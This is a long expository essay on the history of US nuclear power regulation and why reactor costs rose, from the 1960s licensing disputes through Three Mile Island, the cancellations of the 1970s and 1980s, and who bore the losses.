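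Opponents had already stopped two plants by then. In 1964, after local protests, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric abandoned plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, on the California coast close to the San Andreas fault. Protesters also helped defeat a plant planned for the middle of New York City. Fallout from weapons tests had made the public more wary of radiation from any source, but the objectors at Bodega Bay had also identified a real safety problem. Designers of nuclear plants had not previously considered earthquakes, according to IFP, and later studies found that severe ones were possible in many more places than anyone had thought. Builders elsewhere then had to strengthen structures and brace pipes against shaking.

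### Larger reactors and the emergency-cooling hearings

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. A larger core produces more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended mainly on an emergency cooling system that no one had tested in a large reactor.

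Researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a simulated core 9 inches long (a real one was 144), let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident, but they did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, because the model differed from one in so many ways.

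The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some owners would have to run their plants below full power and sell less electricity. The trade magazine Electrical World, which Montgomery and Quirk cite, reported that new cooling requirements would delay five plants and add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor.

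News of the tests leaked, and critics called for a halt to licensing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the interim rules vague and meaningless. Some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's reservations. In early 1972 the AEC began public hearings, which took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways. Walker and Wellock judge that the AEC would have done better to admit the problem and take time to study it, because its haste seemed to confirm that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

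### Calvert Cliffs and the environmental reviews

The most disruptive legal decision of the period concerned environmental effects more than accidents. Power plants return cooling water to rivers and bays 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than they took it, which can harm fish, and nuclear plants release more waste heat than coal plants do. The AEC had long refused to regulate this heat because it believed the law gave it authority only over radiation. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its decisions.

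The AEC complied as narrowly as it could. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and it would not order environmental changes to a plant already under construction until the owner applied to operate it. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, which was being built on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC and won in July 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n*, Judge Wright (1971) ruled that the AEC was "not only permitted, but compelled" to take environmental values into account.

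Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) explains why it was a mistake to wait until a plant was finished before considering changes. By then, any change would cost the utility so much that its costs would outweigh its benefits. The court therefore called for changes to be considered during construction, when they were still affordable, though much more expensive than at the design stage.

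After the ruling, a builder had to wait for the AEC to prepare a detailed statement of the plant's environmental effects and the alternatives, including not building it. The builder might then have to change the design. In late 1971, Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* counted 97 reactors with pending applications, about a third of them under construction. The court had urged the AEC to consider temporarily halting construction, but the AEC let most of it continue because owners had already spent so much that stopping would be very expensive.

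The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal against the ruling. In October 1971 he told the industry not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". There was no general halt, but Electrical World estimated that 48 plants had been delayed by October 1972. Between 1971 and 1973 the AEC also required new water intakes, quieter equipment and similar measures, at an estimated $12 million per plant. Many utilities were adding cooling towers or ponds by then because lawsuits and delays had proved more expensive than building them.

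Opponents and judges caused only part of the delay. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Montgomery and Quirk found that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for plants that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970. Even for uncontested applications, it rose from 8.7 to 28.3 months. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which a licensing board had refused a permit outright. The United States had never decided to build fewer reactors, but it was making them slower and more expensive to build.

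### Radiation limits, LNT and ALARA

In 1934 American radiation experts recommended a "tolerance dose", below which they thought radiation was generally harmless. Genetic experiments then suggested that even small doses could damage reproductive cells. In 1946 the experts adopted the term "maximum permissible dose" instead, to convey that no amount was certifiably safe. By 1961 the AEC limited the exposure of any member of the public to 0.5 rem a year, a tenth of the limit for workers, and the average for large groups to 0.17 rem. (The rem measures the biological effect of radiation.)

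The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, used this kind of reasoning to calculate that 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year if every American received the permitted average dose. The combined dose for about 200 million Americans would be 34 million person-rem a year, or 2,000 person-rem for each cancer. By this reasoning, a hundredth of that dose would still cause 170 cancers a year, and only a dose of zero would cause none. Gofman and Tamplin later raised their estimate to 32,000 and called for zero releases.

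The AEC objected that they had extrapolated from much higher doses. It also said that the whole population could not receive the dose permitted at a plant's boundary, because that limit was calculated for someone who stood there all year round. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller than they claimed. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1% of that permitted in gases.

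If every dose carries some risk and every plant must release some radioactive material, the regulator has to decide how far to reduce doses. Under ALARA, the rule that owners must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", that decision depends on what further reductions would cost. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that in effect cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold. Builders could no longer just meet a generous limit, and might have to add equipment to capture radioactive gases and liquids.

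Suppose a $1 million filter would reduce the public's exposure by 10 person-rem a year for 40 years. At Gofman and Tamplin's rate, those 400 person-rem would cause 0.2 cancers, so the filter costs $5 million for each cancer prevented. If the true risk is a tenth as high, the cost per cancer prevented is $50 million. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model lets a regulator do this calculation, but someone still has to decide how much is reasonable to spend to prevent a cancer.

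Devanney argues that a rule like ALARA can use up any cost advantage nuclear power has, because the cheaper nuclear power becomes, the more spending on safety seems affordable. He cites the historians Bupp and Derian, who noticed that coal seemed just competitive with nuclear power in 1970 and still did in 1976, when coal cost four times as much. However, ALARA applies to radiation doses, while many of the expensive changes of the 1970s concerned earthquakes, fires and warm water, so the rule cannot fully explain the rise in costs. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that a presidential order of May 2025 called for a wholesale revision of US nuclear regulations, so the rule's future is uncertain.

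### A separate regulator, a fire and resident inspectors

By the early 1970s critics were objecting that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. President Nixon had proposed a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. The split made it harder for promoters of nuclear power inside the government to override the safety staff, though it did not itself impose new requirements on builders.

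*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, offers some evidence that slower licensing made plants safer. It found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month, even after allowing for many other differences between plants. This is still a correlation, and most reportable events are far less serious than a meltdown. It is also better evidence for careful reviews than for splitting the AEC, which had already lengthened its reviews before 1975.

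In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The NRC responded with a series of fire protection rules. Builders had to separate main and back-up equipment with barriers or greater distances to keep one fire from destroying both. This is easy at the design stage but can mean moving cables and walls in a half-built plant.

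The NRC also began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 it assigned at least two to each site. Owners must still give them free access, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* by NEI, the industry's trade association, although recent reforms have cut direct inspection by about 40%.

### How a new rule becomes a higher bill

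A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator applies to a plant already built or under construction. Backfits became common because many new rules were introduced while plants were being built. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 book by Charles Komanoff, quoted by IFP.

Suppose a new rule requires stronger supports for a pipe that workers have already installed. Engineers redesign the supports and check what else the new ones affect. If a beam is in the way, the pipe may need a different route, which could affect other systems. Workers then remove the old supports and fit the new ones. An engineer from the period, quoted in *Nuclear Plant Costs* (Davis, 2016), explains that the owner pays for the original work, its removal and its replacement. The replacement is often the hardest of the three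 because the crew has to work around finished equipment.

Other crews might have to wait, and a nuclear site could employ up to 5,000 construction workers. IFP cites a 1980 study in which each worker lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Paperwork also caused delays. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, if one component blocked another, an engineer had to evaluate the conflict and approve a new drawing before anyone could move either one. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times.

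A study from the early 1970s, which Davis cites, traced only about 12% of change notices to regulatory requirements. Many others arose from poor coordination between contractors, or from bad workmanship that failed inspection. The 12% is a share of notices rather than of cost, though, and one order to move a safety system could cost more than many small corrections.

All of this takes time, and the owner is paying interest throughout. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if builders could finish it in one night, so that no interest had time to build up. Let the overnight cost be *C*, the construction time *T* years and the interest rate *r*, compounded continuously. If the owner spends evenly, it spends *C*/*T* each year, and a dollar spent at time *t* gathers interest for the remaining *T* − *t* years. Adding up every dollar with its interest gives:

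total cost = (*C*/*T*) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(*r*(*T* − *t*)) d*t* = *C* × (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

At an interest rate of 10%, the results are as follows:

| Years of construction | Total cost as a multiple of overnight cost | Interest as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.30 | 23% |
| 8 | 1.53 | 35% |
| 12 | 1.93 | 48% |

A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore cost $1.30 billion if it took five years to build and $1.93 billion if it took twelve, with the same equipment. Part of a 10% interest rate only compensates lenders for inflation, so the difference in constant prices would be smaller.

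The cost of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length. If the owner of this plant waits a year before spending anything, it pays no extra interest. Spreading the same spending over six years instead of five adds about $73 million. If the finished plant stands idle for a year while the owner waits for an operating licence, the debt of $1.30 billion grows by about $136 million, and the owner also loses a year's sales. Two-step licensing made this last kind of delay possible.

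A requirement could therefore cost more through delay than through the changes themselves. The emergency-cooling changes of 1971 cost about $4 million per reactor. If they delayed a nearly finished plant by six months after its owner had spent $300 million, interest at 10% would add another $15 million.

Montgomery and Quirk report that interest rose from roughly 17% of a nuclear unit's cost to nearly 30% as construction took longer. Financing costs were also high for the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. IFP put their overnight cost, which excludes financing, at around $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke put the cost with financing at approximately $15,700 per kilowatt.

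### Warnings about cost before any major accident

GE warned shareholders in its 1967 annual report that its early nuclear contracts were still reducing profits. In March 1968 the AEC reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen 15% to 20% in a year. According to Davis, higher prices for labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points. The other causes were more expensive borrowing, longer schedules, new interpretations of the safety requirements and a bigger reserve for backfits (alterations to structures already well advanced). Builders were thus budgeting for backfits three years before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and eleven years before Three Mile Island.

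The AEC's cost estimates for a large plant then rose from about $135 per kilowatt in 1968 to $250 in 1969 and $350 in January 1971. Some of the increase corrected a mistake, because the 1968 estimate assumed no inflation and an interest rate that was too low even at the time. Utilities adjusted more slowly, and their average estimate for plants under construction in 1971 was still $300.

Montgomery and Quirk compared what utilities expected to pay when they ordered reactors with the average cost of the plants completed by January 1977:

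| Year of order | First estimate ($ per kilowatt) | Cost of completed plants ($ per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 |

The figures include inflation, but general construction prices rose by only 88% between 1967 and 1976, so inflation alone cannot explain a threefold overrun. The later rows probably understate the overruns, because the cheapest plants in each group tended to finish first. The AEC admitted in 1973 that essentially all plants under construction had large overruns. Between 1972 and 1976, the cost per kilowatt of newly completed reactors rose by 136%, while construction prices rose by 49%.

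Utilities had reasons to keep ordering reactors. Coal plants were becoming more expensive too, partly because of rules on air pollution, and the price of coal rose sharply in 1974. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that reactors that started up in 1973 produced electricity for about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1974, including construction costs, compared with 1.8 cents for coal plants of the same age. Nuclear power therefore still had an advantage, although the early warnings were evidence that it was shrinking. A more expensive plant could also increase the profit that regulators allowed a utility to make.

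In 1972 utilities in Florida and Iowa switched planned plants from nuclear power to coal, citing higher costs and construction delays. Reactor orders across the country stayed high until 1974, when growth in electricity demand slowed abruptly and many companies had trouble raising money. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered. Orders stopped after 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

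## Three Mile Island, cancelled reactors and who paid, 1974 to 1996

American utilities began to retreat from nuclear power in 1974. In the second half of that year they postponed about half of their nuclear projects, some 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Many of these projects never resumed. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted every reactor that utilities had ordered and then cancelled. It left out plants that companies had only announced, because withdrawing an announcement cost them almost nothing.

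| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

The 100 cancelled reactors made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity utilities had ever ordered. Over the same years, utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about a fifth as much capacity in total. Slower growth in demand affected every kind of power plant, so problems specific to nuclear power must also have contributed to the reactor cancellations.

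### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its fuel kept producing decay heat. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

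Critics had spent years asking whether emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the situation. They had no gauge for the water level above the core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the cooling circuit, and saw that the tank was nearly full. The core lost its cover of water and partly melted.

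Very little radiation escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people in the area received about 1 millirem each on average, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem, roughly what people there receive from natural sources in a year. The combined dose to the 2 million was about 2,000 person-rem. At the rate Gofman and Tamplin had used in 1969, which most specialists thought far too high, that dose would cause one cancer. The main effect on health seems to have been mental distress, most of it short-lived.

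The accident was a financial disaster for the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU). GPU lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990. That year GPU proposed to set aside $229 million to dismantle what remained. By then, one of its subsidiaries had also abandoned another reactor, Forked River in New Jersey, at a cost of $414 million, according to the trade magazine POWER.

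### What the NRC required

The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months after the accident. This hurt the owners of nearly finished plants most. Financially sound utilities paid an average of 13.4% a year on new bonds in 1980, and at that rate ten months' interest on $1 billion came to about $112 million.

The NRC also drew up a long list of changes for operating and unfinished plants. Some, such as more reliable relief valves, better control-room instruments and more thorough operator training, dealt with what had gone wrong in the accident. Others covered fire protection, piping, back-up water supplies and the systems that seal the containment building. Owners had to report serious events immediately and rehearse their emergency plans several times a year. A new plant could not open without an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area. The industry also set up its own inspection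 body, INPO.

How much these rules cost an owner depended on how far construction had got. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Nathan Hultman compared reactor construction times by the year work began. The quickest took about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972. That minimum rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. Reactors of that age would have been about half built in 1979, the stage at which changes are most awkward to make. The pattern fits a costly response to the accident, but interest rates also reached about 20% at that time, and utilities short of cash may have slowed the work themselves.

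The pause in licensing was temporary. By December 1988 the NRC had licensed 110 plants to operate, and they supplied about 20% of the country's electricity, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress. But the NRC granted no permits to start building plants for decades after 1979, mainly because utilities had stopped applying for them.

### Whether the accident caused the cancellations

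Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Government figures give a similar share of 42%, with 52 cancellations before 1979 (see the table above) out of an eventual total of 124 (Energy Information Administration, *Annual Energy Review 2003*).

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) reply that the later cancellations were more serious. By their count, utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. The Energy Information Administration found the same change. It recorded no cancellations of reactors under construction until 1980, then 18 in three years. Most of the plants cancelled early on were "paper" plants, many of which had no site.

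Poberejsky and Gex also estimate what would have happened without the accident. They use synthetic control, which combines other countries' records to approximate the United States, and treat the gap that opens after 1979 between the real and synthetic countries as the effect of Three Mile Island. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today. But orders had already collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered 107 reactors in the three years to 1974 and only 13 in the next four. Because reactors could take a decade or more to license and build, that collapse would have opened a gap in the 1980s anyway, and the method cannot separate its effect from the accident's.

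The same paper attributes 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution to the accident. This estimate assumes that reactors would have become about three times as powerful as they are and that nuclear power would have made up 94% of the grid, so it is better read as an extreme case. The underlying point is still sound, because the coal plants that replaced reactors harmed people who breathed their smoke, and no utility recorded that harm.

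In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler accept that the accident raised costs by adding requirements and lengthening construction. They object only to treating it as the main cause of the industry's decline. The figures on new orders support them, since orders had almost stopped by 1975, before the accident. The accident probably mattered much more for reactors already under construction.

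### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration took the reasons for each cancellation from the rulings of state commissions or from the utilities themselves. Most reactors had more than one:

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast growth in demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
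| A state refused permission | 6 |

Until 1973 utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, enough to double it in ten years. By 1982 their forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%, depending on the region. At 3%, doubling takes 23 years, so a reactor planned for 1985 might have no customers until the next century. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but Koomey calculates that they had at least 30% more from 1975 to 1984.

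Utilities' finances were also deteriorating. Under the usual rules, a utility could not charge customers for a plant until it produced electricity. Until then, the utility recorded the expected return on the unfinished plant as income, although it received no cash. These entries made up 4% of private utilities' profits in 1965 and 41% in 1980. Investors noticed, and by 1980 the average utility's shares were worth only 70% of the assets behind them. Issuing more shares to pay for a reactor therefore reduced the value of existing owners' shares, which a utility could avoid by cancelling the reactor.

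No utility named regulation as its only reason. This probably understates the effect of regulation, because stricter rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, which the table records as a shortage of money or a cheaper alternative. Utilities may also have chosen their reasons carefully, because they had to persuade a state commission that they had acted sensibly before they could recover their losses, and an unforeseeable fall in demand was a good defence. However, *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions*, a separate survey by the S.M. Stoller Corp. for the Department of Energy, found much the same causes: finance, lower demand, unpredictable licensing and hostile state governments.

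*Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, a new study of individual reactors by Aksoy, Böse and colleagues, warns against using the 45% failure rate by itself to predict how other energy technologies will fare, since it hides the timing of the cancellations and the economic conditions behind them. Treating the 100 reactors as 100 decisions to avoid a hazard would also be misleading. Fear of accidents contributed to many of the cancellations, through regulation and state politics, but most of these plants would have struggled to find customers or lenders even without that fear.

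### How regulators divided the losses

Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors, nearly 7% of what they spent building power plants from 1972 to 1982. State commissions, which set the prices that private utilities may charge, decided who would pay most of this cost.

A commission first asked whether the spending had been prudent. It looked at whether the utility had good reason to start the plant, spent economically, was right to cancel, and did so promptly once the case for cancelling was clear. Shareholders bore any spending that failed this test, although the company could deduct it from its taxable income. Commissions rarely faulted the original decision to build, because nuclear power had looked like the cheapest option. They argued more often about whether the utility should have cancelled sooner.

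The commissions then had to decide how much of the prudent spending to charge to customers. New York let utilities recover all of it, plus a return on any unpaid balance. Oregon allowed nothing for the two Pebble Springs reactors, because voters had just passed a measure against charging customers for property not in use. Most states compromised by having customers repay the money over several years, usually ten, without a return on the balance.

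The compromise cost shareholders money even when customers repaid the full sum, because the repayments were spread over years without interest. For example, a utility might spend $100 million and recover $10 million from customers at the end of each year for ten years. At an interest rate of 10%, those payments are worth about $61 million at the outset, so shareholders lose the other $39 million, before tax. Spreading the repayment over twenty years, at $5 million a year, raises the loss to $57 million.

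Taxpayers then absorbed part of it. A utility could deduct its entire loss in the year it cancelled the plant, which cut its tax bill at once, and it repaid the tax only gradually as money came in from customers. The government was in effect making an interest-free loan. The Energy Information Administration modelled the result for a typical cancelled plant under the usual compromise:

| Years over which customers repay | Investors' share | Customers' share | Taxpayers' share |
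|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

These are the middle estimates, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Investors paid less than half of the cost in every version. Taxpayers always paid more than investors, which gave utilities a reason to cancel plants they might otherwise have finished.

Some commissions were tougher. California's refused to let San Diego Gas and Electric recover most of the financing costs of its Sundesert plant, so that investors would carry more of the risk of failure. Commissions in North Carolina, Oklahoma and Massachusetts were more generous, allowing a partial return on the unpaid balance because utilities might otherwise have been unable to keep supplying their customers. Because electricity was essential, a utility in worse financial trouble could pass on more of its losses.

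### Shoreham

The new rule on evacuation plans was decisive at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island. When the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed the plant in the 1960s, it expected to pay about $70 million. The reactor was essentially complete by 1984, and it eventually cost about $5.5 billion.

In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, resolved that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident. Long Island is narrow and its roads are crowded, and people living east of the reactor would have had to drive towards it to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county. LILCO wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic, but a state court ruled that a private company had no power to do this.

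The NRC allowed LILCO to test Shoreham at up to 5% of full power from 1985, but the plant never sold any electricity. The NRC later changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's plan without local cooperation, and it approved a full-power licence in April 1989. Cuomo and LILCO had already settled their dispute on 28 February, agreeing that the company would sell the plant to a state agency for $1 and that the agency would dismantle it.

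In return, the state accepted a series of price increases, beginning at about 5% a year, that would let LILCO recover most of its investment. In 1985 the state commission had barred LILCO from recovering about $1.4 billion, roughly a quarter of the plant's cost, because it had managed the construction poorly. Shareholders bore that loss and had also gone five years without dividends on their ordinary shares. Customers paid most of the rest, and taxpayers covered some of it through LILCO's tax deductions. Long Islanders had demanded the restriction and also paid for most of it, which is unusual among the cases so far.

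### The Washington bond default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities in Washington state, had no shareholders. In the 1970s it set out to build five reactors on three sites with three different designs. In January 1982 it cancelled the fourth and fifth, which were 25% and 17% complete, after spending about $2.2 billion.

The consortium had financed the plants with bonds, and eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to repay their shares whether or not the plants ever ran. The Energy Information Administration noted in its April 1983 study that a public utility had to recover losses on a cancelled plant from its customers or default on its bonds. Two months later, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts. The consortium could not pay, and in July it defaulted on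 $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

The default moved the loss from electricity customers to the bondholders, many of them ordinary savers who had thought municipal bonds were safe. They sued the utilities, the banks that had sold the bonds and others involved, and settled for about $750 million, a third of what they had lent.

Customers still paid for the consortium's other failures. The federal power agency for the region had guaranteed the bonds for the first three reactors, so its customers went on repaying them, although only the second reactor ever opened. Work on the first stopped when it was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion. OTA, an office that advised Congress on technology, concluded in its report on the industry that nuclear power had become an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

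### The developers' share

The developers' investors lost roughly $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion of the $10 billion spent on reactors cancelled by 1982, or less than a fifth. Publicly owned utilities, which had no shareholders to charge, had spent $4.2 billion of the total on six reactors, including the two in Washington. The estimate assumes that investors bore 25% to 32% of the remaining $5.8 billion, the range that the Energy Information Administration modelled for ten-year repayment. It is rough because actual rulings varied widely, but the agency also concluded that the great majority of the cost fell on customers and taxpayers, who had little or no say in the decisions.

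Reactor manufacturers lost future business, although utilities usually owed them a fee for cancelling. In its 1979 annual report, General Electric still expected nuclear power to play a significant role. Poberejsky and Gex count 14 General Electric reactors that utilities abandoned during construction in the five years after that report.

Shareholders lost much more later in the 1980s, mostly on plants that did open. State commissions applied the prudence test to these plants too, and refused to let utilities recover well over $10 billion of their cost from customers. In January 1988 Public Service Company of New Hampshire became the first large American utility since the 1930s to go bankrupt, because of the Seabrook plant. Even so, customers paid most of the cost of the finished reactors, including most of the overruns.

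Utilities had therefore ordered reactors under an arrangement that left most of the risk with others. A 1978 law made this harder by opening the way for independent companies to sell power to utilities. Koomey quotes the former regulator Peter Bradford, who argues that such competition ended nuclear construction because investors now had to carry the risk of overruns and cancellations. Competition helps to explain why orders did not recover, but not why they collapsed, since the collapse came four years before the law. Rhodes (2016) reports in *Nuclear Reactions* that when companies applied to build reactors again in the 2000s, nearly all the plans that survived were in the Southeast. Utilities there could still pass prudent costs on to their customers, and in nearly every state they could start charging for the financing before a plant was finished.

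## How much of the rise in reactor costs came from safety rules

American reactors became several times more expensive between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and researchers still disagree about how much of the increase safety rules caused. If the rules caused most of it, the United States restrained a useful technology by making it too expensive to build. If poor management caused most of it, the industry itself was largely responsible for making reactors too expensive, and we can learn less from nuclear power about what it costs to avoid a hazard.

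### How fast American costs rose

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The agency converted every plant's costs into 1982 dollars and removed interest, so the resulting figures measure the land, labour, materials and equipment that each plant needed.

| Construction began | Reactors | Overnight cost expected at the start ($ per kilowatt) | Actual overnight cost ($ per kilowatt) | Construction time (months) |
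|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 112 |

Eight of the reactors in the last two rows were only about 90% complete, so their figures are partly forecasts.

Including financing, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the 1966–67 group to about $3,100 for the 1974–75 group. About 75% of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment. Interest contributed less than one might expect, because inflation exceeded the interest rate in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

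The agency then examined why some plants needed more labour and materials than others. Other things being equal, overnight cost rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began. The agency attributed this to stricter rules at the start of construction, partly offset by the industry's growing experience. A 1% longer construction time was associated with a 1.2% higher overnight cost.

These two results give a rough idea of how much of the rise the rules might explain. At 9% a year, the cost doubles over the eight years between the 1966–67 and 1974–75 groups. Construction time rose by 45% over the same period, which corresponds to a further 56% rise in cost. Together, these would roughly triple the cost, which actually rose by a factor of 3.8. On this reading, the rules in force when construction began account for about half of the proportional rise, and longer construction for about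 a third.

Neither figure measures only the effect of regulation. The 9% would also include the effect of anything else that changed steadily from year to year. New rules introduced midway through construction made it take longer, but so did idle crews, low morale and poor scheduling. The agency said it could not use its data to separate the managerial causes from the regulatory ones.

Its figures do suggest that management mattered a great deal. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, though both groups faced the same federal rules. Only the first group's construction costs fell with experience. Some of the difference may be because the more capable utilities chose to run their own projects.

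Utilities also misjudged the savings from building bigger. A plant with 25% more capacity would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. It typically took 18% longer, which raised the cost by 22%, so the larger plant cost about 7% more per kilowatt.

### Plants caught by Three Mile Island

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of the three worked, says in its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, that these made up 58% of all reactors ever built. The three concluded that rising costs were not inherent in the technology, because the increase was much milder in many countries than in the United States.

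*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* compared US reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later with those finished before it. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. Nordhaus quotes these figures in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* and argues that regulation was responsible. Overnight cost excludes interest, so an increase this large suggests extra work as well as delay.

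The comparison does not isolate the effect of the accident. Utilities had begun most of the later group in the 1970s, and costs were already rising from one year's new projects to the next. In the government's figures, reactors begun in 1968–69 cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier. The average reactor begun in 1968–69 took just under nine years to build, so it would have been finished around the end of 1977, before the accident. The accident's effect also varied widely between reactors. St Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction in 1979, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

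Nordhaus replies that regulation caused the earlier rise too. Reactors completed under the rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 took more than two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. This supports his case, but a 25% increase is far too small to explain the increases in the table, and the AEC had reported rapidly rising costs three years before the ruling.

Koomey and colleagues object to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, because reactors take years to build. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues make the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They point out that, by Lovering's own figures, interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

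Leaving out interest makes the estimated effect of the accident too low. Suppose construction takes 11 years instead of 5 and the interest rate is 5% above inflation. Interest then adds 33% to the overnight cost instead of 14%, so a plant with 2.8 times the overnight cost would have about 3.3 times the full cost. Leaving out interest is a bigger problem for the claim that other countries avoided large increases, because a country's overnight costs could stay level while its plants took longer and longer to finish.

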